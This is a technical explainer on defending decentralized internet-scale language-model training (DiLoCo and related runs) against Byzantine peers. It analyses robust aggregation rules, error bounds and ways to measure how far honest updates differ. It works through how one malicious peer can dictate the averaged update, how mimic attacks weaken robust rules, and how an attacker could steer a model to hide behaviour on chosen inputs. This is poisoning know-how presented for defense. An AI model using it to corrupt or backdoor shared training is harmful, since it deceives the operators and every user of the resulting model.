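# Robust aggregation of pseudo-gradients in low-communication training

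## What peers exchange when they synchronize rarely

In distributed machine learning, robust aggregation means combining updates from many computers when some of them may send wrong ones. Low-communication training trains one model on machines that are far apart and connected only by ordinary internet links. Each machine works alone for many steps, then sends the others one large update. Both apply when people who do not know or trust each other train a model together.

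Both build on data-parallel training, the usual way to train a model across many machines. Each machine, or peer, holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own batch of data. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. The peers average their gradients and all take the same step against that average, so their copies stay identical. Every step therefore requires an exchange as large as the model itself.

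Peers can exchange gradients at every training step inside a data centre, but over the internet this is too slow. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes the training of a 10-billion-parameter model on nodes across three continents. The links between nodes carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second, compared with up to 3.2 terabits per second for the InfiniBand networks of a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient for that model is 160 gigabits, which would take 40 seconds to send once over the fastest of those links and 320 seconds over the slowest. One training step took about 23 seconds, so peers that exchanged gradients at every step would have spent most of their time waiting.

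### One round of DiLoCo

The usual remedy is to exchange less often. *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that most later systems start from. It uses an inner optimizer to train each peer's copy of the model in the ordinary way, and an outer optimizer to update the shared model once per round. With n peers and H inner steps, round t runs as follows.

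1. Every peer starts from the same shared parameters, θₜ₋₁.
2. Peer i takes H steps on its own share of the data with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which scales each parameter's step by running averages of its past gradients. Peer i ends with its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. Peer i subtracts where it ended from where it began: Δᵢ = θₜ₋₁ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient.
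4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ̄ = (1/n) · (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ).
5. The outer optimizer treats Δ̄ as if it were a gradient and takes one step with Nesterov momentum, which adds a decaying memory of earlier rounds. The result is the new shared model, and the next round begins.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write the fifth step out in full. In the notation used here, with outer learning rate η and outer momentum μ, it reads:

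mₜ = μ · mₜ₋₁ + Δ̄

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · (Δ̄ + μ · mₜ)

A pseudo-gradient points from the end of local training back to its start, so the outer optimizer subtracts it, just as an ordinary optimizer subtracts a gradient. Some code uses the opposite sign. For example, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defines a peer's update as end minus start and adds it. Both conventions give the same model, but a filter that compares directions must account for which one is in use.

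In the original experiments, eight peers trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500. The inner learning rate was 0.0004, after 1,000 warm-up steps, and each peer used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers and settled on Nesterov momentum with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. The peers started from a model that had received 24,000 steps of ordinary training, and each took another 64,000 steps in only 128 rounds.

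The result was a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same total compute reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. Exchanging updates less often raised perplexity only slightly, by 2.9% at H = 1,000 compared with H = 50. The plain average also did slightly better than a merging method that uses the signs of the updates, the only alternative the team reports trying.

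Those models were small, and later work has had mixed results. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) reproduced the main result and trained models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, with four peers in Canada, Finland and two American states. The peers worked alone for about 67.5 minutes at a time, then spent about 300 seconds averaging. Acker and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model of about 550 million parameters whose loss fell smoothly but which learned badly afterwards. After fine-tuning, it scored 24.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing yields 25%, while the same model trained the ordinary way scored 33.0%. Switching back to ordinary training after the DiLoCo phase did not repair it. This result may not generalize, since it comes from one small model, and a far larger one trained with rare exchanges did not collapse in this way. Still, it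 shows that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, even when every peer is honest.

Each peer in DiLoCo keeps its AdamW optimizer state to itself, because Douillard and colleagues found that sharing it tripled the traffic for no significant gain. The other peers therefore receive only a single vector as the record of 500 steps of work, and to check it fully they would have to redo those steps from the same data and optimizer state. DiLoCo also copes well with missing updates. When Douillard and colleagues dropped each peer's update with probability one half, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even with different data on each peer. That experiment did not test updates that arrive on time with the wrong contents, which are a different problem.

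Three related methods change how often peers exchange or what they send. In *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), peers still exchange at every step, but each applies a mathematical transform to its momentum and sends only the largest components of the result. DisTrO, Nous Research's system that builds on DeMo, also exchanges at every step but reduces those components to their signs. SparseLoCo, by Sarfi and colleagues, keeps DiLoCo's rare exchange and sends only a few per cent of the pseudo-gradient's entries, in two bits each.

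Peers save traffic by synchronizing less often and by sending less each time, and these savings multiply. In a comparison by Sarfi and colleagues on a 512-million-parameter model, each peer in ordinary training sent 1.02 gigabytes 2,445 times, or about 2.5 terabytes in total. With DiLoCo at H = 15, each peer sent 512 megabytes 163 times, or about 84 gigabytes. With SparseLoCo, each peer sent 17 megabytes 163 times, or about 2.8 gigabytes, and the final loss was within 0.01 of ordinary training.

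### What one bad peer can do to an average

A Byzantine peer is one that may send anything. The term comes from a thought experiment in computer science about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. It covers both malice and malfunction, because a saboteur and a failing memory chip can produce the same vector, and a rule that combines updates has no information about motives. The number of Byzantine peers in a round is b.

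An attacker in this setting wants to slow the training, stop it or steer it. To slow it, the attacker cancels part of the honest peers' progress, which wastes expensive computing time. To stop it, the attacker pushes the parameters so far off that the model stops working. This approach is crude, and operators can recover by going back to a saved checkpoint, as the INTELLECT-1 team did when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out simultaneously without any attack. Steering is subtler, because the attacker wants a finished model that looks normal on average but behaves as the attacker chooses on certain inputs.

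With a plain average, one peer is enough for any of these. Consider a single parameter and 20 peers, of which 19 are honest. Their pseudo-gradients for that parameter are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.9, which sum to 19 and average 1.0. The twentieth peer would like the average of all 20 to be −5. It sends 20 × (−5) − 19 = −119, and the average is (19 − 119) / 20 = −5. In general, a peer that wants the average to equal z sends

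n · z − (the sum of all other updates)

and gets exactly z. It can do this for every parameter separately, so one peer in 20 can place the whole shared update anywhere it likes. If it sends −19, the average is zero and the work of 19 peers disappears. If it sends −39, the model moves one full average update backwards. The outer momentum then carries part of that false average into later rounds.

To hit the target exactly, the attacker has to know the sum of the honest updates. If it doesn't know the sum and sends 20 × (−5) = −100, the average is −4.05 instead of −5. This is enough to sabotage training but too imprecise to steer it carefully. How much an attacker can know depends on how peers exchange their updates.

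*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run of the same name in which each peer uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to online storage at a location that all participants can see. Peers need not upload simultaneously, so one that waits could read honest updates before composing its own, unless the timing rules prevent it. The designers clearly anticipated something like this, because their scoring system penalizes peers that appear to copy. An attacker could also use the posted updates to work out what an unremarkable update looks like in that round.

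INTELLECT-1 averaged its updates in a ring. Each node received a partial sum from its neighbour, added its own update and passed the result on. No node in such a ring sees the full set of individual updates, which limits what an attacker can learn. It also makes defence harder, because a median or a filter needs the separate updates and the ring produces only their sum. A malicious node could also alter the partial sum that passes through it, tampering with other peers' contributions as well as its own.

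Each peer could download every other peer's update and combine them itself, but large uncompressed updates take a long time to transfer. At INTELLECT-1's size, with one byte per parameter and 14 nodes, each node would have to download 130 gigabytes per round. At 500 megabits per second that takes about 35 minutes, nearly as long as the 38 minutes of training between exchanges. Splitting the parameters among the peers, so that each combines one slice, would avoid most of this traffic, but each peer would have to trust the others to combine their slices correctly. SparseLoCo's updates are small enough for every peer to download all the selected ones, as peers did in Covenant-72B. Compression was introduced to save bandwidth, but it also makes it practical to replace the average with a safer way of combining updates.

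### A yardstick for safer rules

What should a safer rule achieve? It cannot recover the honest average exactly, because nobody knows which peers are honest. A reasonable demand is that its error stay in proportion to how much the honest peers disagree among themselves. Let A be the average of the n − b honest pseudo-gradients and F the output of the rule when the Byzantine peers send whatever they please. The rule is robust with constant κ if, for every possible set of updates,

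‖F − A‖² ≤ κ · (1 / (n − b)) · Σ ‖Δᵢ − A‖²

where the sum runs over the honest peers only and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. That distance is the honest spread. A smaller κ means a better rule. The Byzantine peers must also be in the minority: if ten peers out of 20 agree on one update and ten on another, no rule can tell from the numbers which camp is honest.

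We can apply the definition to the 20 peers from before, where the mean squared spread of the 19 honest values is 0.30. The plain average was −5 and the honest average was 1, so the squared error was 36, or 120 times the spread. The attacker could have made this error as large as it liked by sending a more extreme value, so no finite κ exists for the average. The median, the middle of the sorted values, is 0.95, because −119 falls at one end of the list and the two middle values are 0.9 and 1.0. Its squared error is 0.0025, less than a hundredth of the spread, and would be the same if the attacker had sent −119 million. This one example doesn't establish κ for the median, since κ has to cover the worst case. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) tabulates constants of this kind for five rules, including the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median.

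A small κ guarantees a small error only if the spread of the honest values is small compared with the length of the update that the peers are trying to agree on. Suppose the 19 honest values still average 1.0 but lie ten times further apart, from −8 to 10 in steps of 1. The same attacker now pulls the median down to 0.5, which removes half of the useful update. The rule and its κ have not changed, but the error is larger because the honest peers disagree more.

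### Who could join the large runs

For a long time this was mostly a theoretical concern for language models, because whoever ran the training also chose the machines. Three training runs over the internet show how that has changed.

| Run | Model size | Exchange | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | every 100 steps | compute providers, through the operator's platform |
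| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | every step | participants on a whitelist |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | every 30 steps | anyone with the hardware, through a blockchain |

Lidin and colleagues class the first two runs as whitelisted and their own as permissionless. They have an interest in drawing that line, and for INTELLECT-1 it is a little less sharp than the label suggests. Prime Intellect invited "anyone" to contribute in its launch post, *INTELLECT–1*, though through its own platform, with easier use of people's own hardware to come later. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* also describes open contribution as a goal of the project. In practice, 30 providers supplied the machines, on at most 14 nodes at a time, and all the nodes were inside one private network, so somebody had to admit each of them. The safeguards that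 Jaghouar and colleagues report for that run suit such a setting. A node that sent no sign of life for six seconds was removed, which handles crashes but not nodes that deliberately send false data.

Peers joined Covenant-72B by registering on the Bittensor blockchain. The main barrier was hardware, since each peer was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were submitting at any time and 16.9 were included in the shared update, which had a limit of 20. Before averaging, the system scored submissions with Gauntlet and scaled the selected ones relative to their median length, so a submission of −119 among submissions of 1 would not have entered the average unchanged.

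The example of one bad peer in 20 is about the right size for a real run. The number of registered peers is a poor guide to how many separate owners control them. An attacker who wanted half of the 20 places would need 80 of those processors, and its submissions would have to score well enough to be chosen. That would be expensive for a prankster, but not for a well-funded company or a state.

Robust rules are now needed in practice, and the literature has offered them for years, but most were designed for a different kind of update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), for instance, analyses Krum, a rule that picks a single submitted vector by its distance to its neighbours. The guarantee holds only if the noise in one worker's gradient, times a factor that depends on the number of workers and attackers, is smaller than the gradient itself. If the noise is too large, the paper suggests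 using a bigger batch, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

That reasoning fits a single gradient, where all honest workers start from the same point and differ mainly through random sampling. With H = 1 and a plain inner optimizer, a pseudo-gradient is such a gradient scaled by the learning rate. With H = 500, it is the sum of 500 AdamW steps, and only the first starts from the shared model. After that, each peer follows its own path, on data that may differ from everyone else's. Some of the random noise should cancel over so many steps, but the differences between the paths may build up, and larger batches would not remove the part that comes from different data. The balance between these effects determines how far an attacker can deviate while staying within the spread of honest updates. A defence designed for single gradients may therefore not work on an update that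 sums hundreds of steps.

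## Measuring how far honest updates differ after many local steps

The damage an attacker can do under a robust rule depends on how large the honest spread is compared with the honest update. The relative spread measures this by dividing the honest spread by the squared length of the honest average. H affects security mainly by changing this ratio.

### Noise, data and drift

A simple model shows which way H pushes. Suppose each peer takes plain gradient steps with inner learning rate γ. Every gradient it computes has three parts: a signal g that all honest peers share, an offset dᵢ that comes from peer i's own data, and noise from the random choice of batch, which is new at every step. Suppose also, for the moment, that the signal and the offset stay the same throughout the round. After H steps the pseudo-gradient is

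Δᵢ = γ · (H · g + H · dᵢ + the sum of H noise terms)

The signal and the offset point the same way at every step, so both grow in proportion to H. The noise terms point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √H. Let G be the length of g, ζ² the average squared length of the offsets and σ² the average squared length of one noise term. With many peers, the honest spread is about γ² · (H²ζ² + Hσ²), and dividing by the squared length of the shared signal gives

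relative spread ≈ (ζ² + σ²/H) / G²

With invented values of G = 1, σ = 10 and ζ = 0.5, the relative spread is about 100 at H = 1, 3.6 at H = 30 and 0.45 at H = 500. Rare exchange therefore helps the defender in this model, but differences in the data keep the spread from falling below 0.25 at any H. At H = 500, those differences already account for more than half of the spread.

The model leaves out client drift, which arises because each peer computes its gradients at its own current position and the positions move apart. Let the smoothness constant L be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the parameters move. After h steps, the data offsets have moved a typical peer about γhζ away from the others, so its gradient can differ from theirs by a further L · γhζ. Over a whole round, these extra differences add up to as much as γHL/2 times the direct effect of the data. A similar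 calculation for the noise gives a factor of the same order, so peers drift even when they all draw on the same data.

Drift is therefore a small correction when γHL is far below 1. When γHL is far above 1, the peers are effectively training in different regions of the loss surface, and the simple formula no longer applies. L describes the worst case, though. Local steps bring peers back together where the surface curves upward, like a valley, and move them further apart where it curves downward.

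The covariance of a whole H-step update is the sum of the covariances of the single steps plus the covariances between different steps. The √H rule sets the second sum to zero, as *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Momentum makes that sum positive because each gradient feeds into several later steps, but over hundreds of steps this mostly delays the noise rather than enlarging it. Drift matters more, since a peer that strays early in the round takes all its later steps from the wrong place.

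### Two bounds that seem to disagree

The relevant proofs come from federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and a central server combines their updates. Two of these proofs appear to support opposite conclusions about H. Both define the final error as the average squared gradient of the honest peers' joint loss, which is zero when training has converged.

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, gave what they believed to be the first Byzantine-resilient analysis of training with many local steps. Their server runs an outlier filter that tolerates fewer than a quarter of the peers being Byzantine. They prove that the error settles below a bound of the order

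H · (σ²/B) · (1 + d/n) + H · ζ²

where B is the batch size, d is the number of parameters, and σ² is now the noise from a single example. A further factor for the attackers' share multiplies the noise term. Both terms grow with H, so the bound suggests that rare exchange makes attacks worse.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, reach a bound that falls with H. It covers any rule with a finite κ, provided that the server rarely selects too many attackers in one round. The part of the error that never goes away is at most

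165 · κ · (σ²/H + 6ζ²)

with σ² the noise in one inner step. The proof follows the simple model closely:

1. The honest spread after H steps is at most 3Hγ²σ² + 18H²γ²ζ². These are the two terms of the simple model, with larger constants to allow for drift.
2. A robust rule turns this spread into a squared error of at most κ times as much.
3. Dividing by (γH)² converts the error from the scale of an update to the scale of a gradient, which gives κ · (3σ²/H + 18ζ²).
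4. The convergence argument multiplies the result by 55.

An attacker can exploit both sources of difference between honest updates. The noise term σ²/H arises because honest peers draw different batches, and it shrinks as H grows because H steps average H batches. The data term ζ² arises because their data favors different update directions, and no amount of averaging over one peer's data removes it. The bound is useful for showing how the error scales, but its constants are too large to predict the error's size. At κ = 0.05, the bound is about 8σ²/H + 50ζ².

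The two results are compatible because both are upper bounds, and an upper bound that grows with H is not evidence that the error does. Data and Diggavi's older bound is looser because their proof allows for all H noise terms pointing in the same direction, so it bounds the squared length of the summed noise by H²σ²/B. Allouah and colleagues get a quantity that grows only linearly with H. As they point out, the older bound also leaves an error of order H · (σ² + ζ²) even when nobody is attacking. Ordinary analyses of local training have no such error.

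In any case, the older theorem gives no useful guarantee at language-model scale. With d = 72 billion parameters and n = 20 peers, its factor for the number of parameters, 1 + 4d/(3n), is about 4.8 billion. The theorem also allows a failure probability of at least 0.92 per round with 20 peers, so it guarantees nothing after two rounds. Data and Diggavi intended it for servers that sample thousands of phones.

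*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2021) shows that the error floor from the data disappears if any n − 2b honest peers would, on their own data, arrive at the same best model as all the honest peers together (the paper's f is the b used here). This condition holds automatically when peers sample from one common source. The server discards the b submitted models farthest from the current shared one and averages the rest. If the honest peers compute exact gradients, training converges to the correct solution despite the attackers, at a rate comparable to training without them. With noisy gradients, an error proportional to σ² remains.

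The result requires a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl whose curvature never falls below some μ > 0, and it limits the number of attackers to b/(n − b) ≤ μ/(3L). With one attacker among 20 peers, μ must be at least 16% of L, so the bowl has to be nearly round. Neural networks do not have losses of this shape, but the more modest point that overlap between the peers' data affects security as well as model quality still applies to them.

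### The condition on the inner learning rate

Allouah and colleagues prove their bound only for γ ≤ 1/(16LH), which keeps γHL, the product that governs drift in the simple model, at or below 1/16. At the largest learning rate allowed, the drift terms in the theorem add at most about 0.013σ²/H + 0.05ζ². If H rose with γ fixed, those terms would grow roughly like Hσ² and H²ζ², and the theorem would soon stop applying. The other two proofs restrict γ similarly. Data and Diggavi set it to 1/(8HL), and Gupta and colleagues require γ ≤ μ/(16HL²).

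When the learning rate is proportional to 1/H, peers that take twice as many local steps make each one half as long, so they move no farther before they synchronize. They base the same movement on twice as much data, so the benefit in the theorem is that of a larger batch. With a fixed budget of inner steps, taking more steps per round also leaves fewer rounds, and other parts of the bound shrink only with the number of rounds.

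Allouah and colleagues used this scaling in the experiments that accompany the theorem, setting γ = 1/H and varying H from 5 to 35. They trained small image classifiers with 150 clients on FEMNIST (handwritten characters, divided unevenly among the clients) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, divided evenly). Going by their layer sizes, the networks had about 2.4 million parameters for FEMNIST and 1.3 million for CIFAR-10. The server sampled 26 clients per round for 500 rounds on FEMNIST and 29 clients per round for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10. It mixed each update with its nearest neighbours, then combined the results with a trimmed mean. Thirty clients were Byzantine in the FEMNIST runs. For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives 15 and its appendix gives 30. The team tested four published attacks (sign flipping, "fall of empires", "a little is enough" and mimic).

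Accuracy rose with H under the stronger attacks, as the theorem predicts, but the paper shows this only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Clients at H = 35 also processed seven times as many examples per round as clients at H = 5, so the saving is in communication rather than computing. The experiments are good evidence that extra local steps can help a robust rule when the step size shrinks as H grows, though the models tested were thousands of times smaller than those people now train over the internet.

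DiLoCo does not meet the theorem's condition on the learning rate. Douillard and colleagues varied H from 50 to 2,000 but list a single inner learning rate for all the runs, whereas the 1/H rule would have required them to cut it fortyfold across that range. On a bowl-shaped loss, plain gradient descent stays stable up to γ = 2/L, which is 16,000 times the theorem's limit of 1/(8,000L) at H = 500. Practitioners tend to choose learning rates near the upper end of what trains stably, so γHL in a real run is probably well above 1.

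All three proofs also assume that the inner optimizer takes plain gradient steps. AdamW rescales each parameter's step, so the length of an update is a poor guide to the length of the gradients behind it, and σ² and ζ² no longer translate directly into spread. If two peers' local running averages differ for a long time, the difference acts like a difference in data and does not average out over the round.

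Belilovsky and colleagues show that AdamW peers depart from ordinary training even when drift has no time to occur. Rescaling each peer's gradient and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first and then rescaling. On a model of 178 million parameters, ordinary data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.880. The team then split the same total batch among more peers:

| Peers | Loss at H = 1 | Loss at H = 30 |
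|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.932 | 2.952 |
| 64 | 3.157 | 3.208 |

With 64 peers, about five sixths of the damage was already present at H = 1. This comparison is rough because the two columns also use different outer optimizers (plain averaging at H = 1, Nesterov momentum at H = 30). The figures measure loss, not spread, but they matter for security because a robust rule is meant to recover the honest average, and with AdamW that average is itself off target. The bound of κ times the honest spread does not include this error.

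So none of these theorems limits the final damage for DiLoCo as people run it. The per-round guarantee that κ expresses still holds with any optimizer and any H, because it does not depend on how the peers produced their vectors. But the size of the spread is unknown and has to be measured.

### Measured similarity of DiLoCo updates

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Douillard and colleagues averaged it over the pseudo-gradients of eight peers, at H = 250, 500 and 1,000. They did this with the data divided at random, and again with the data divided by topic-like clusters so that each peer saw a different kind of text. They plot the results as curves and describe them in words.

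Similarity rose with H in both cases. The team called this perhaps unintuitive, and suggested that longer rounds average out the noise while the peers move in a similar general direction. This matches the simple model, although none of the proofs cover the setting, which used AdamW and a fixed inner learning rate. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) also treats pseudo-gradients at small H as noisier, but assumes this rather than measuring it. The DiLoCo evidence covers only a fourfold range of H on a small model, so it does not show at what H drift would begin to outweigh the averaging of noise.

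The updates were much more alike when the peers shared data, and their similarity hardly varied. When the peers had different data, going from four peers to eight, each with a narrower slice of the text, reduced the similarity further. Late in training, as the inner learning rate fell towards zero, similarity increased among peers with shared data, as one would expect if drift was fading. Among peers with different data, the average similarity did not increase, but its variation did. Douillard and colleagues suspect that each peer was settling into its own nearby low point of the loss.

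One further observation allows a rough estimate of the spread. With different data, the length of the averaged pseudo-gradient fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of peers. For m honest updates of equal length ℓ and average pairwise cosine c,

squared length of the average = ℓ² · (1 + (m − 1) · c) / m

relative spread = (m − 1) · (1 − c) / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

If ℓ did not change with the number of peers, the average shrinks like 1/√m only when c is close to zero. The updates would then be nearly perpendicular, and the relative spread for eight peers would be close to 7. This is an inference from one sentence in an appendix, and a cosine of 0.05 would fit that sentence about as well as zero. Still, it suggests that a model can train well on updates that have little in common, as long as every peer is honest and the plain average preserves what the updates share.

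A robust rule has less room. Its output is certain to point in roughly the right direction, within 90 degrees of the honest average, only if κ times the relative spread is below 1. For 19 honest peers, the formula gives:

| Average cosine | Relative spread | κ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 18 | 0.056 |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may not reach them. Still, DiLoCo's success when workers train on very different data, which Douillard and colleagues present as robustness, does not show that it would withstand an attack under the same conditions.

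### Measuring the spread in an honest trial

Before opening a run to strangers, an operator can measure the spread of honest updates in a trial with only trusted peers. The trial should use the same inner optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size per peer, data split and number of peers as the planned run, since each affects the spread. The procedure below needs no labelled attacks and adds little computation.

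1. At the end of a round, save every peer's pseudo-gradient before the system averages or rescales it. If peers compress their updates, save the compressed version too, because that is what a robust rule will receive.
2. For each layer of the model, compute the inner product of every pair of updates, and of each update with itself. For 20 peers this gives a table of 20 by 20 numbers per layer. Adding the tables of all layers gives the table for the whole model.
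3. Calculate the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. Record the median and the lowest values as well as the average, since one honest peer with unusual data can look exactly like an attacker.
4. Divide each update's length by the median length in that round, and record the largest and smallest ratios.
5. Calculate the relative spread. The squared length of the average update is the mean of all entries in the table, and the honest spread is the mean of the diagonal entries minus that number.
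6. Repeat this early in training, in the middle and while the learning rate is falling.

Layer-by-layer figures matter because the cosine for the whole model can hide disagreement in a layer that contributes little to the update's length. Suppose that one layer contributes 1% of the squared length of every update and the peers are perpendicular there, while they agree with a cosine of 0.6 everywhere else. The cosine for the whole model is 0.594, which does not reveal that an attacker could do almost anything in that one layer. Belilovsky and colleagues give a related reason for looking beyond a single total. For a given total variance, the variance in the worst direction is smallest when it is equal in all directions. AdamW does not equalize it, because it rescales parameters one at a time and does not remove the correlations between them.

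Each pseudo-gradient's length needs to be compared with the median length in its own round rather than with a fixed number. Douillard and colleagues note that pseudo-gradients shrink during training as the inner learning rate falls, so a limit set in the first week could be far too high by the last.

Comparing each update with a single reference direction takes less computation than comparing all pairs. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores each update as c · (1 − its cosine with the reference), where c is here a setting between 0 and 1. Without attackers, the paper's reference is a running average of earlier combined updates. For a trial run, the average of the other peers' updates in the same round also works. That average must exclude the update being scored, or the update will seem to agree with the group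 when it doesn't. For example, among 20 perpendicular updates of equal length, each has a cosine of 0.22 with the average of all 20.

Two variations on the trial help separate the causes of the spread. The operator can run it once with shared data and once with the planned data split, and the difference in spread is the part that comes from data. The operator can also repeat the shared-data version at a quarter and at four times the planned H, keeping the inner learning rate fixed. If noise dominates, the relative spread should fall about fourfold each time H quadruples. If the spread levels off or rises, drift has become comparable to noise, and a longer round would make an attacker's updates harder to detect.

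## Choosing a robust aggregation rule

For a given honest spread, the choice of rule determines how much error an attacker can cause. Most of the literature uses four rules: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median. All four have a finite κ as long as attackers are in the minority, but they discard different amounts of honest work.

### Four rules on seven vectors

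In a small example, seven peers train a model with two parameters. Five honest peers send A = (1, 2), B = (2, 1), C = (2, 3), D = (4, 4) and E = (6, 0). Their average is (3, 2) and their honest spread is 5.2. The other two peers are attackers, and the operator assumes b = 2.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values of each parameter separately and keeps the middle one. It tolerates any minority of attackers and needs no estimate of b. Since the middle value can come from a different peer for each parameter, the result may be a vector that no peer sent.

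The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It deletes the b largest and b smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2b, which is three here. If more than b peers attack together, at least one of their extreme values remains after trimming and can shift the average by any amount.

Krum compares whole vectors and outputs the one with the lowest score. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022), a vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours. The original analysis of Krum requires n to exceed 2b + 2, so tolerating two attackers takes at least seven peers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses unsquared distances and n − b neighbours, counting the vector itself, so two programs that both implement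 "Krum" can select different peers.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. It has no closed-form solution, so a common method starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the vectors, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the current guess. A distant vector therefore moves the guess no further than a nearby one, so the rule tolerates any minority of attackers.

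The table below shows what these rules produce when both attackers send (−10, −10) and when both copy peer A. The last row adds nearest-neighbour mixing, a preparatory step explained later. Errors are squared distances from (3, 2).

| Rule | Both send (−10, −10) | Error | Both copy A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (−0.71, −1.43) | 25.6 | (2.43, 2) | 0.3 |
| Median | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (2, 2) | 1.0 |
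| Trimmed mean | (1.67, 1) | 2.8 | (1.67, 2) | 1.8 |
| Krum | (2, 3) | 2.0 | (1, 2) | 4.0 |
| Geometric median | (1.88, 1.18) | 1.9 | (1.19, 2.01) | 3.3 |
| Mixing, then median | (3, 2) | 0 | (1.4, 2) | 2.6 |

Every robust rule removes most of the damage from the crude attack, but the plain average does best against the copies. The three identical vectors appear to be the centre of the group, so Krum outputs A itself and the geometric median lands close to A. Peers D and E, which hold the unusual data, lose most of their influence.

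Karimireddy and colleagues call this copying a mimic attack and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five attackers among 25 workers. When each worker held different digits, the average reached 92.7% accuracy, the geometric median 78.9%, the median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%. When all workers drew on the same data, all four scored between 90% and 93%.

The same rules can fail even without an attacker. Suppose 11 peers send −1 and ten send +1. The average is about −0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, the same result they would give without the other ten. Karimireddy and colleagues ran an attack-free test with 20 workers whose data differed greatly and some digits much rarer than others. They measured an accuracy of 98.8% for the average, 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the median.

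### Grouping or mixing the updates first

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose as a remedy, takes three steps before the rule runs:

1. Shuffle the n vectors at random.
2. Divide them into groups of s.
3. Average each group and pass the averages to the rule.

Averaging in groups of s divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s. However, one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so the attackers' share can also rise by a factor of s. That share must stay below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the two medians. With 20 peers and two attackers, groups of two are safe because at most two of the ten averages are bad. Groups of five leave only four averages, and the attackers could corrupt half of them. Bucketing doesn't help with the seven vectors above because pairing them gives four groups, and six times out of seven the attackers land in different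 groups and corrupt half the averages.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this randomness with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its n − b nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the rule to the mixed vectors. In the first attack of the example, the five honest vectors are each other's nearest neighbours, so each becomes exactly (3, 2) and the median recovers the honest average. In the mimic attack, the copies count as near neighbours of A, B and C, and mixing makes the median worse.

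Their experiments suggest that mixing usually helps. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them malicious, and gave the honest workers very different digits. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.0%. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks, including mimicry.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
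| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The two figures for bucketing are identical, as expected, because groups of two reduce the seventeen vectors to nine, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median. Workers in these runs sent their momentum at each of the 800 steps, so the results are for much smoother and more frequent updates than DiLoCo's.

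### What the constants allow with 20 peers

Chen and colleagues list the exact constants that follow from the proofs in *Fixing by Mixing*. For 20 peers they give these upper bounds on κ:

| Rule | One attacker | Two attackers | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or geometric median | 4.5 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Krum | 6.3 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.84 | 4.5 |
| Lowest κ possible for any rule | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

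The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee when attackers are few. A rule's guarantee is useful only if κ times the relative spread stays below 1, and the spread depends on the cosines from the honest trial. With one attacker among 20 peers, the trimmed mean needs an average cosine between honest updates above about 0.22, while the median needs about 0.81 and Krum about 0.86.

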